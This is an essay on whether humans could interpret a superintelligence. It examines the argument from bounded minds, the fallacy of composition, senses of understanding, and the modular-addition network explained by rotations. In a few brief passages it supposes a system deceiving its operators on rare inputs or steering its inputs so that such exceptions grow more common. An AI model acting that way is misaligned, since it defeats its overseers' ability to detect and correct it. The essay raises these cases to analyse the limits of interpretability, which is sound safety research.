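# Can Humans Interpret a Superintelligence? Bounded Minds, Collective Understanding and the Fallacy of Composition

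## The argument and the meanings of "understanding"

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Interpretability research tries to help people understand how AI systems work and behave. Some researchers doubt that it could ever succeed with a superintelligence. They argue that one human mind can hold only a limited amount, that people who each understand a part of something may still not understand the whole between them, and that a weaker mind cannot reliably foresee what a stronger one will do. None of these reasons depends on the details of a particular machine. Whether interpretability could succeed matters in practice because some proposals for keeping advanced AI safe depend on people being able to look inside it and recognise, say, an attempt to deceive them. The question is also philosophical, because the answer depends on what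 we mean by "understanding".

### Neural networks and the attempt to read them

The AI systems in question are neural networks, which are long calculations that turn one list of numbers into another. The input numbers represent, for example, a text, an image or a board position. The network multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sums (a common one replaces every negative number with zero) and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The intermediate results are called activations. They differ with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Researchers call the units that carry single activations neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chat assistant, is a network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word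 or word fragment that might come next. Most such models are transformers, in which components called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another.

Training sets a neural network's weights, starting from random values. The network produces an answer to an example, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the answer is, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After enough repetitions, the network can do the task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers design only this process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

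*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the interpretability researcher's position with that of a biologist who knew every reaction in every cell. Researchers can read each weight, record each activation exactly, repeat any experiment and alter any part of the network, but they do not know how the system does what it does.

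Some of these systems already do things that their makers cannot. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention superhuman play at Go and poker. Sharkey and colleagues add predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do at all. These abilities are far narrower than the definition of superintelligence requires, but they mean that researchers have for some years had to study machines that outperform them at the task in question.

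Early interpretability researchers mostly built models simple enough to read, such as decision trees. As larger networks took over, researchers began to ask why a network had made a particular decision, for example which pixels in a photograph had mattered. Mechanistic interpretability, a later line of work, studies how a network solves a whole class of problems. It works from the bottom up, explaining behaviour by the network's internal parts and their causal links. Its units are features and circuits. A feature is a pattern in the network's activity that stands for something, such as a concept. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one step of the computation.

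### The argument

Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks's June 2022 post *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* states the doubt compactly. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. The post goes through research areas that might reduce this danger, rates each for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and ends each entry with the criticisms people make of it.

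One of the areas is transparency, Woodside and Hendrycks's word for interpretability. They give it three dots for importance, the top of their scale, because they argue that models would be far more controllable if people could intuitively understand what they were doing. They warn that people who lose the ability to understand machine-learning systems may also lose their sovereignty over what those systems decide. They give the area one dot each for neglectedness and tractability, because many people work on it and, in their view, it has repeatedly missed its own goals. They offer the criticisms mainly "for epistemic humility" and do not necessarily agree with all of them. Hendrycks has since made much of the same case more forcefully in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary that recommends spending less on mechanistic work and more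 on top-down interpretability, which starts from system-level regularities or from patterns spread over many neurons.

The 2022 list mixes several kinds of point. It includes a complaint that tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the American defence research agency, have produced nothing solid. It also includes the observation that humans cannot explain how they recognise an image either, along with Michael Polanyi's line that we know more than we can tell. Among these points are a few sentences about the limits of minds. Woodside and Hendrycks remark that graduate students in machine learning often do not know what is going on outside their own small area, and they ask how anyone will understand an intelligence that is quicker and broader. A person might understand some small aspect of what such an agent does, they argue, but concluding that a group of such people could understand the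 whole agent would commit the fallacy of composition, the error of inferring that a whole has a property merely because its parts have it. They add that less smart people do not reliably understand smarter ones, because anyone who could reliably predict a smarter person would be similarly intelligent.

Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. A human mind can hold only so much.
2. A superintelligence exceeds what a human mind can hold.
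3. If each part of a system is understood by someone in a group, it does not follow that the group understands the whole system.
4. Whoever can reliably predict a more intelligent agent is about as intelligent as that agent.

Woodside and Hendrycks conclude from these that people are unlikely to understand "all aspects of a superintelligence". This is a cautious conclusion, because they claim only that such understanding is unlikely, and only when it has to cover every aspect. Hardly anything is understood that completely; no single engineer understands every aspect of an airliner. Somebody who could tell whether a superintelligence was lying to its operators would understand one aspect of it, and quite possibly the one that mattered. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has defended a bolder claim, that advanced AI would be incomprehensible to humans.

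Together, the premises that a human mind is limited and that a superintelligence exceeds that limit rule out one person having the whole system in view. But people could share the work, as they do with a particle accelerator, which nobody understands alone. The point about groups is meant to block this reply, but as it stands it shows only that a group's understanding of the whole doesn't follow from each member's understanding of a part. The group may still understand the whole. Similarly, the fact that every member of an orchestra can play her own part doesn't guarantee that the orchestra can play the symphony, but with something more, such as a score and some rehearsal, it can. A group of specialists might likewise come to understand a whole system if they had something besides their separate knowledge. Some properties even pass from parts to whole with no help (a wall of red bricks is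 red, though a wall of small bricks need not be small). To show that collective understanding is impossible, the argument would need the much stronger premise that no arrangement of people, notes and instruments could ever yield an understanding of the whole, a premise Woodside and Hendrycks do not assert.

Unlike the other three premises, the claim about prediction states something close to an impossibility. Yampolskiy has offered a proof of a related result, and if the claim held, it would need little support from the other premises. Its weakness is that it concerns predicting an agent, while the conclusion concerns understanding one, so a reader has to assume that the two are the same, or at least that neither is possible without the other.

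That supposition is doubtful, because the word changes meaning within the passage itself. Woodside and Hendrycks say that successful research would produce tools that let a person predict how a model will behave in various situations without testing it. A few paragraphs later they say that labelling every one of a model's millions of neurons would still not make it interpretable, and they explain "interpretable" in brackets as "simulable, enable crisp post-hoc explanations, highly decomposable". Those are three further meanings, and an argument that is sound for one of them may fail for another.

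### Simulating, decomposing, explaining

The three terms in the brackets come from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton noticed that machine learning papers repeatedly called models interpretable without defining the term, and he concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. In his view, a claim about interpretability is meaningful only once its author has chosen a definition.

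The strictest definition is simulability, which Lipton spells "simulatability". A model has it if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that what counts as reasonable is subjective, but human capacity is so small that the disagreement can span only a few orders of magnitude. Simulability therefore depends far more on a model's size than on its type, so a decision tree with a great many branches fails the test, while a very small neural network might pass. He adds that a large model may need little work to produce one answer, as in a large tree where any single case follows one short path from root to leaf.

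Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each part of the model must have an explanation that makes sense by itself, but nobody has to hold the whole model in mind. For example, one branch of a decision tree may stand for all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is above 150. Lipton warns, however, that the meaning of a part can depend on the rest of the model. In a simple linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who read only that weight could wrongly think they understood it.

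Post-hoc explanation accounts for a decision without following the calculation that produced it. A second system may put the decision into words, a heat map may mark the pixels that mattered, or the model may present similar past cases, much as a doctor cites case studies. People understand one another in this way. Lipton observes that humans are not transparent in the stricter senses, and that the process by which a person decides may be separate from the process by which she explains. But a plausible explanation can be false. Lipton cites admissions decisions that officials attributed to "leadership" or "originality" but that disguised discrimination. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an explanation can be faithful to a network's behaviour, in that it yields the same outputs, and still describe steps that the network never takes. Their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, requires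 the intermediate stages to match as well.

Another of Lipton's senses, algorithmic transparency, concerns training rather than the finished model. Training provably reaches a unique solution for a linear model, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

### Predicting, controlling, verifying

Other definitions consider only what the investigator can do, not what goes on in her head. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as more precise control. Someone who predicts a model's answers from its past answers alone doesn't understand it in this sense, because she isn't using knowledge of its mechanisms. Someone who uses that knowledge to control the model more precisely does, even if she can't fully predict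 its behaviour.

Verifying differs from both. To verify a system is to establish that it satisfies some stated condition, ideally for every possible input. A person can do this without understanding how the system works. For example, running a small network on every input is a conclusive check, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) counts it as zero understanding of the network's internals. The paper measures how much an explanation of the mechanism has captured by how much computation it saves, compared with that exhaustive check, in proving a bound on the network's errors.

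Philosophers have long disagreed about what understanding is. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), a paper on whether AI models understand anything, sorts the accounts into a few families. On causal accounts, to understand something is to grasp what would happen if particular things were changed. On other accounts, understanding is a kind of mastery, a set of abilities that carry over to new cases. Still others emphasize seeing how things are connected, or compressing many cases into one underlying rule.

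Queloz and Beckmann offer a plausible explanation of why we use one word for all of these abilities, which is that in humans they mostly occur together. Someone who can explain an illness well can usually also diagnose it and say what a treatment would do, so one ability is good evidence of the others. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this inference is risky for language models, in which many mechanisms of uneven reliability contribute to one output. It may also be risky when applied to the people who study these models, though they don't discuss that. A laboratory can learn to suppress a behaviour that nobody there can explain, and it can produce a convincing explanation that is no use for making predictions.

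### Grasping something and taking another's word for it

A further distinction, between knowing that something is true and understanding why, applies to all of these senses. A person may know, in the ordinary meaning of the word, that a theorem is true because a mathematician she trusts has told her so. She may act on it with full confidence, but she does not understand why it is true and could not repair the proof if somebody changed one of the assumptions.

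Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who follow the view that understanding a phenomenon means grasping an accurate explanation of it, make a similar point about AI using the example of an oracle that gives answers without reasons. One can believe the oracle only on outside grounds, such as its having been right before. In their view, mechanistic interpretability aims instead at belief based on the content of the explanation. Lipton gives a more everyday example, in which a doctoral student asks her adviser where to submit a paper and he names a conference. The advice may be excellent, but she cannot combine his knowledge with hers because he has given her only its result.

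The distinction matters to the argument in two places. First, a superintelligence might explain itself, and people might have good reason to believe the explanation without being able to follow it. They would then know something about the system by trusting it, or by trusting another machine that had checked the explanation. Second, nearly everyone in a large research group relies on trust in the same way for nearly everything outside their own part of the work. The point about composition does not settle whether the group as a whole understands anything that its members take on trust from one another.

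### Three levels

What one would have to hold in mind also depends on the level of description. The vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that a machine which processes information can be described at three levels, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply his scheme to neural networks. The computational level gives the goal of the computation and why it suits the task. The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents its input and output, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level describes how the algorithm is carried out physically or numerically, which for a network means multiplying activations by weights on some chip. People know practically everything about a network's implementation, and the knowledge they lack is mostly about the algorithm.

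We therefore need to specify the level at which a superintelligence is said to exceed a human mind. At the level of implementation it certainly does, but so did systems built long before superintelligence was a concern, as a very small network shows.

### A network that adds

The network comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). It is old for the field and was very simple even for its time, but it remains one of the most thoroughly explained networks. It performs addition modulo 113, in which numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again from 0, as hours do on a clock, so that 100 plus 50 gives 37. The network is a transformer with a single layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it then gave correct answers for practically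 all the others too.

The sizes they report add up to more than 226,000 weights, so one answer takes about a quarter of a million multiplications. A person doing one multiplication every ten seconds, eight hours a day with no days off, would need nearly three months to work out 100 plus 50 this way. By the standard of simulability, then, people do not understand a machine that adds two small numbers.

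By reading the weights, Nanda and colleagues found a procedure that fits on a few lines. The network treats each number as a rotation. Suppose that every step from one number to the next turns a pointer by k/113 of a full circle, that is by an angle w = 2πk/113. A number a then corresponds to the angle wa, and the network represents this angle by its cosine and its sine. It does the same for b. Next it combines the two rotations by means of identities from school trigonometry:

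cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It now has the direction of the pointer after both turns. Because a full circle brings the pointer back to where it began, the wrapping-round at 113 takes care of itself. Finally the network gives a score to every possible answer c, by turning the pointer back through the angle that belongs to c:

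cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

If c is the right answer, the pointer returns exactly to its starting position and the cosine is 1, its maximum.

One rotation speed would be enough in principle, but with little margin. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 turns the pointer through 112/113 of a circle, so its cosine is 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network increases the margin by using five speeds at once, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adding up the scores. The waves all peak together at the right answer and partly cancel everywhere else, so if all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 gets about 1.4.

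Several kinds of evidence support the claim that the network really does this. The last stage of the network, which turns the neurons' activity into scores, consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at these five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the whole. The formula for the scores accounts for 95 per cent of their variation. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, it fell by 70 per cent. The second result supports their account but also shows that it is incomplete. The clean procedure does the job better than the network, so the network also contains something the procedure does not describe, a residue of noise or leftover memorisation.

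The result is mixed across the different senses of understanding. People cannot simulate the network, but they can simulate the algorithm with a pocket calculator. Decomposition works for most of the network. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in a single frequency accounts for over 85 per cent of the neuron's variation, and accuracy stayed the same when the researchers replaced those neurons with the formula. The other 79 neurons have no description as neat. The account is unusually good as an explanation after the fact, because it is based on the intermediate steps as well as the answers.

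Anyone who can add can predict the network's answers without interpretability. Knowing the algorithm also makes it possible to predict the effects of interference, for example that deleting frequency 35 will do damage and deleting frequency 36 will not. During training, the network at first memorises its examples and fails on all other sums. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rises abruptly, which is called grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they could measure the rotation mechanism separately, and they found that it had been growing steadily since about pass 1,400. They could not predict when the jump would come. Deleting frequencies also gave them a modest kind of control, since they could break the network or improve it on purpose.

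Brute-force verification is easy here, with only 12,769 cases to run, but verification through the mechanism was harder. Yip and colleagues complain that Nanda and colleagues had described what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Working on a sister network, with a somewhat different algorithm and a modulus of 59, they found that each neuron in effect contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. Added together, the rectangles approximate an integral whose exact value is two thirds of the cosine score for the answer c. This let them prove limits on the layer's error without running it on every input. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, still thought it unexplained how the neurons' separate contributions make up a whole solution. Their answer, for a simpler two-layer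 network, is a sort of majority vote. Each neuron gives a noisy signal at one frequency, and the noise cancels because the neurons are spread so evenly around the circle. Several teams thus spent three years on networks that add, and the three teams described here each studied a slightly different network.

One explanation does not cover every network that does the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings leads to different circuits for the same addition. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports a finding about the first layer of neurons that contradicts the formula Nanda and colleagues had fitted. An explanation at the algorithmic level describes a particular network, and a critic may fairly ask how much of it applies to a larger one.

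Some of what was found in the toy carries over to a larger model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds six and eight to get fourteen, in ordinary base-10 arithmetic, and then converts fourteen into February. It does not add modulo 12, even though it represents the months in a circle. Like the toy, it adds using waves, here with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the paper traces the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one layer. But the procedure that uses these waves is different, and nobody could have guessed it from knowing how the toy works.

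The example bears on the argument about superintelligence because it shows that a system's size does not determine how much a person must grasp to follow it. A few lines of trigonometry describe the procedure carried out by more than 226,000 weights. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the description is short because the task is simple, and that nothing guarantees a short procedure for a hard task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that it is "a conjecture" that humans can understand the algorithms of networks which generalise, and they hold that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless this is true. Nanda and colleagues also had the advantage of having set the task themselves. They therefore knew the task at Marr's computational level before they looked at any weights, and could check any guess about the mechanism against a sum they knew how to do.

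## How much a single mind can understand

A superintelligence would do much harder things than the adding network, and the people studying it would still have bounded minds, with finite memory, speed, attention and lifetimes. Such a mind can face a limit of size, where there is too much to take in. Hardly anybody could learn a telephone directory by heart, for example, although every line of it is easy. It can also face a limit of kind, where understanding requires a concept it cannot form, as a dog cannot form the concept of a prime number however long it lives. More time, more people or a better summary can help with a limit of size, but not with a limit of kind. The premise that a human mind can hold only so much concerns size. Some of its defenders conflate the two limits, although the evidence for each is very different.

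### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and his co-author Hiscott state the argument from size most plainly in their AI Frontiers commentary. Whatever distinguishes one model from another is in its weights, which take up terabytes in today's advanced models (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). People want an explanation they can work with, ideally one that fits into short-term memory. That limits it to about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, and the file of weights is a billion times larger. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if so short a summary were possible, engineers could probably have built a far smaller and more efficient model instead. They quote a similar point from a 2018 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if simple rules existed for recognising pedestrians in images, programmers would have solved the problem ages ago.

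Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that a summary can capture a model's core features, but they worry about what it leaves out. Much of a model's complexity handles cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks often arise in these edge cases. They also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who wrote that people looking for an explanation tend to search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions. A summary of a self-driving car's behaviour might cover every ordinary street but omit the one case a safety investigator would care about, a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

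The point about edge cases is good, but the inference from file size is weaker. The adding network takes up about 900 kilobytes at four bytes a weight, yet the procedure it learned fits in a few hundred bytes. Designers choose the number of weights before training, so that number reflects the resources they had as well as what the network learned.

### The shortest program

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states the argument in terms of Kolmogorov complexity instead of file size. Rao treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to interpret. The Kolmogorov complexity of f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as f on every input. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, because a program written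 in one language can run in another if a fixed-length interpreter is added. Rao represents the human limit by a threshold k, and counts a function as interpretable if its complexity is at most k.

The main theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, f and g disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) then could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

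This is certainly true, almost by definition, since K(f) is the length of the shortest perfect description and anything shorter must be imperfect. The proof shows that a shorter explanation is wrong on at least one input, but not which input or how many others there are. The theorem holds equally whether the explanation fails on a single string of gibberish or on half of all medical questions. Rao also gives a lower bound on the size of the worst mistake, but it is only the smallest possible difference between two outputs. If a system outputs a finely graded number, such as a probability, that difference may be too small to matter.

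Another theorem in the paper would be much more damaging if it held in full. According to Rao, any explanation of a random yes-or-no function that is even slightly shorter than the complete table of answers must get at least a quarter of them wrong. The proof multiplies the number of possible explanations by the chance that a given one does better. For the longest explanations the theorem covers, this product is far greater than 1, so it gives no bound on the probability. The reasoning works for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the length of the table. Even so, we could infer little about neural networks from the corrected result, because a network that correctly answers questions outside its training data has learned some regularity, and a random function has none.

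No general method exists for computing Kolmogorov complexity, so we cannot assume that the shortest program equivalent to a particular language model is anywhere near a terabyte long. Kolmogorov complexity also depends only on a program's outputs. The shortest program that gives the same sums as the adding network is one line long, so Rao's theorem allows a perfect one-line explanation of that network.

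The measure also leaves out how long a program takes to run and how hard it is to understand. A one-page program could play Go perfectly by trying every possible continuation to the end of the game and choosing the move that guarantees the best result. It would never finish in practice, and reading it would not explain why one move was better than another. A telephone directory, by contrast, is long but easy to understand. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes an earlier paper by José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague that distinguishes the amount of information in something from the difficulty of understanding it. The Go program also weakens Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that a short explanation would have made the large model unnecessary. A network may be large partly because it has to answer quickly, and a short description of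 what it does may not provide a quick way of doing it.

### When a simplified explanation is enough

Rao concludes that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret and negligible error all at once. The argument requires the unavoidable error to grow as models become more complex, but the bound Rao relies on does not grow. The conclusion still holds for any system whose complexity exceeds the human threshold by enough if "negligible" means no mistakes on any input, but Rao has not shown it if "negligible" allows a few mistakes or small ones.

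The paper's more useful proposal is that anyone who demands an explanation should first state its purpose. Rao defines a purpose by which inputs matter, how much error is tolerable and what types of explanation are acceptable. An auditor examining a lending model needs a different explanation from a customer who was refused a loan. The customer's explanation has to hold only for applications like hers, and an explanation for some of the inputs never needs to be more complicated than one for all of them. Rao shows that it also helps if the inputs that occur in practice vary in fewer ways than they could in theory, as photographs do compared with random arrangements of pixels. The proof divides the inputs into small regions and gives one answer for each. If inputs with 1,000 coordinates really vary in only ten ways, a tolerance of one tenth requires about ten billion regions, ignoring constants,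 instead of a number with a thousand zeros. Ten billion entries are still too many for anyone to read, so a usable explanation must exploit some further structure in the function, as the trigonometry did.

People rely on incomplete explanations all the time. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the example of a car's differential, the set of gears that lets the two driven wheels turn at different speeds. A simulation of every atom in the differential would predict more than a mechanic can, including the moment when a worn tooth slips. But the mechanic's explanation lets her predict very precisely how the differential will behave as long as the gears interlock properly, and she can easily check whether they do by inspecting the teeth.

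Yampolskiy is more critical of simplification. He writes that an adult explaining something to a small child can give only a greatly oversimplified version or a simple but irrelevant one, which he calls a lie. His own examples suggest that the difference matters a lot. A five-year-old who hears that a seed from the father and an egg from the mother join together has learned something true, even though the explanation omits DNA, and she can work out from it that a baby needs two parents. The story about the stork is false and teaches a child nothing about babies.

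A simplified explanation is inadequate when nobody can tell where it stops applying, or when a single failure is intolerable. Rao distinguishes expected error, which is the average over the inputs a system is likely to meet, from worst-case error, which is the largest error on any input. Suppose an explanation is right for all but one input in a million. Its expected error is tiny, but a model that handles a hundred million requests a day will meet about a hundred exceptions every day. These exceptions hardly matter in a spelling checker. But if they are the occasions on which a system deceives its operators, an explanation such as "it tries to be helpful" could be very accurate on average and still omit what the operators most need to know.

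The average also depends on which inputs turn up. An attacker who looks for the exceptions will make them much more common, and so might a system clever enough to influence its own inputs. Explaining the usual behaviour is therefore seldom enough for safety. Asking a narrower question about the output may help. Someone who wants to know only whether a model is trying to mislead its user needs just a yes or a no for each input. This reduced function may be far simpler than the whole model, which Rao's theorem allows but nothing in the mathematics guarantees.

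### Reading the weights

Read as text, at six bytes a word, the one-terabyte file contains about 167 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, without stopping to eat or sleep, would need about 1,270 years to finish it. Ten thousand readers who divided it among themselves would need about 46 days, or four and a half months if they worked eight hours a day. Organisations of that size exist, so the amount of reading alone does not make the task impossible.

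The readers would not have learned much, though. If each weight takes two bytes, a "word" here is three numbers, and each reader has gone through about 50 million numbers whose effects depend on numbers in other people's shares. Lipton's flu-risk model had the same problem on a very small scale, since nobody could interpret one weight without knowing the others. Dividing the labour gets all the numbers read, but whether ten thousand people could then put their shares together depends on how the system divides into parts and how the group organises itself.

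### Truths closed to a mind

The philosopher Colin McGinn believes that humans also face a limit of kind, which he calls cognitive closure. A mind is cognitively closed to a truth or concept if its make-up prevents it from ever grasping it. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) calls McGinn's version of the position the most developed and lists the problems he applies it to: how the mind relates to the body, what the self is, and whether we have free will. McGinn thinks these problems have ordinary scientific answers, not supernatural ones, and that our minds cannot reach them, though a differently built mind might find them obvious. Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which lie beyond minds built like ours. Jerry Fodor thought that any mind with a definite structure would probably have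 such limits.

It is plausible that some truths are beyond human understanding, since every other animal has such limits and it would be odd if we had evolved without any. It is much harder to show that a particular problem is beyond us, because an unsolved problem looks the same to us whether it is impossible for us or only difficult.

Vlerick and Boudry distinguish representational closure, in which a mind cannot even represent the right answer, from psychological closure, in which it can represent the answer but cannot grasp it. In the second case, people might write down a correct theory, use it and test it without ever feeling that it makes sense to them. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's conclusion requires representational closure, that his evidence supports at most psychological closure, and that he moves from one to the other by using "understanding" in two senses. Vlerick's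 earlier paper, *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (2014), rejects the closely related inference that some truths must be closed to us because our brains are limited. It also connects the question with the idea of the extended mind, according to which notebooks, instruments and other people can form part of a person's thinking. For example, a student with pencil and paper can calculate the distance between two points in seven-dimensional space, even though nobody can picture such a space.

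The distinction is especially useful for neural networks. The weights and the arithmetic already give people a complete and correct representation of the machine at the lowest level, so representational closure is impossible there. If a superintelligence built this way were closed to us, the closed part would have to be at Marr's algorithmic level. It might involve an alien concept, one that matters to the machine's computation but that no person could come to understand. We need experiments to find out whether capable networks contain such concepts, because McGinn's list of philosophical problems can't settle it.

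### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligence would be both unexplainable and incomprehensible. He defines unexplainability as the impossibility of giving an explanation of certain decisions that is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility is the impossibility of any human completely understanding a 100 per cent accurate explanation of certain decisions. Because the definitions require total accuracy or complete understanding, both claims could be true even if people understood nearly everything about nearly every decision.

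To illustrate unexplainability, Yampolskiy imagines a bank whose neural network approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that lists every fact and weight is a copy of the network. One that mentions only the two most important facts is readable, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them. He remarks that the problem would remain if the explanation were for another AI, which implies that this part of his argument isn't about the limits of human minds.

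Yampolskiy then compares explanation to lossless compression, which lets a computer restore the original file exactly. No method can shorten every sequence, because there are more sequences of a given length than there are shorter ones. Some sequences are therefore incompressible, but this does not prove that a superintelligence's decisions are among them. Yampolskiy also objects that a system limited to decisions it can explain would sometimes have to pass over the best one. This would happen if the best decision were ever incompressible, but he does not estimate how often that would be the case.

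One of Yampolskiy's examples, which supports the other side, is a chess program that sacrifices its queen and explains the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. This proves the move is right, and a good player can check the proof, but it doesn't show how the program found the move. Someone deciding whether to accept a superintelligence's advice may need only such a proof, while someone who suspects the system's motives will need to know how it arrived at the advice. Yampolskiy treats an ideal explanation as a proof of correctness and then brings in Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which some true statements about numbers have no proof in a given formal system. He argues that if decisions correspond to such statements, some decisions must be unexplainable. But a decision that a computer has made always has a finite derivation, which is the computation that led to it. The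 problem is again one of size, because the derivation may be far too long for anyone to read.

Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensibility relies heavily on intelligence tests. Students in demanding university courses are expected to have higher scores. On the quantitative section of the GRE, an American exam for graduate study, students aiming for the mathematical sciences average 163, while those interested in history average 148. Yampolskiy infers that each concept requires a certain level of ability, and predicts that people would be unable to understand any concept that required an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high.

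These numbers cannot support the conclusion. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people, with an average of 100 and, on most tests, a standard deviation of 15. A score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above the average. If the usual bell curve held that far out, about one person in 10^23 would reach it, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived. So nobody has an IQ of 250 because of how the scale is constructed, and it is unclear what it would mean for a concept to require one. The GRE averages show which students choose which subject, not what a historian could learn about mathematics in ten years. Yampolskiy also allows that the order may be reversed for verbal scores, which does not fit a single scale of ability, and he grants that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it.

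Some people follow in an hour what others cannot follow in a month, and the gap between a superintelligence and the cleverest human might be wider than any gap between humans. But the tests mostly measure how much people manage in a fixed time, and slowness is a limit of size. Yampolskiy's comparison with small children has a similar weakness, because a five-year-old who cannot follow an account of fertilisation will follow it at fifteen, though adults have no comparable growth ahead of them.

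He offers one more argument for a limit in kind, from his earlier work on the space of possible minds. A human mind has a finite number of states and some other minds have more, so a human mind cannot contain a full copy of every other mind. The argument holds if understanding a mind means having a separate mental state for each of its states. But by that standard, nobody could understand a mechanical counter with enough digits, even though a child can see how each wheel carries over to the next.

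### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, takes the opposite position. His argument, as summarised in Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, starts from computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, and such a program can in principle emulate everything a physical object does. Universal machines differ only in memory and speed, and one can always add more of both. Deutsch argues that people are universal in a corresponding way, because they can create explanations, and concludes that there is only one type of person, the "universal explainer". According to the show notes for Christian Transhumanism's interview *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, it follows that no categorical difference separates us from an alien species or a superintelligent AI.

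The interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast objected that many people never manage to explain quantum computing, or even much simpler things. Deutsch answered that the obstacle may be in the hardware for people with brain damage, but that a failure affecting 24 per cent of the population must be in the software, by which he means what people have learned and how they think. He offered no test for telling the two apart, and he conceded that we do not yet know enough about the brain.

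A more basic difficulty is that a person can run a program without understanding it. She could work through the adding network by hand and learn nothing about rotations. Universality of computation guarantees that she could follow the steps. Deutsch also needs to show that someone who can follow any steps can find an explanation of them, and the theory of computation doesn't show this. Even if he is right that no kind of explanation is beyond human minds, they are still limited by memory and speed. A superintelligence would have more of both, and a notebook adds to a person's memory without making her think faster.

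Yudkowsky and Soares argue more modestly, on the If Anyone Builds It page, that intelligence is a natural phenomenon which people could in principle understand. They begin with the history of science. Vitalists believed that physics and chemistry could never account for life, and Lord Kelvin, one of the leading physicists of his time, was still defending a "vital principle" in 1903. Claims that something will always be mysterious have usually proved wrong. This record is suggestive, but it is lopsided because mysteries can be solved and can hardly ever be proved insoluble.

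Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger argument from regularity. Bees build hives but cannot build dams, whereas human brains, produced by much the same genes as those that once made people good at chipping handaxes, went on to invent nuclear reactors. If each task required its own machinery, there would be no general principles of intelligence to find. Since one kind of brain can do so many unrelated things, something general must be at work in it. They add that some of these principles are already known, such as precise ways of weighing a hypothesis's simplicity against its fit with the evidence. People also fully understand Deep Blue, the computer that beat the best human chess player, because programmers wrote it by hand and anyone can look up what each piece of its code does. Superhuman performance is therefore not inherently incomprehensible, though this example covers only a narrow field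 and a machine that was not trained in the modern way.

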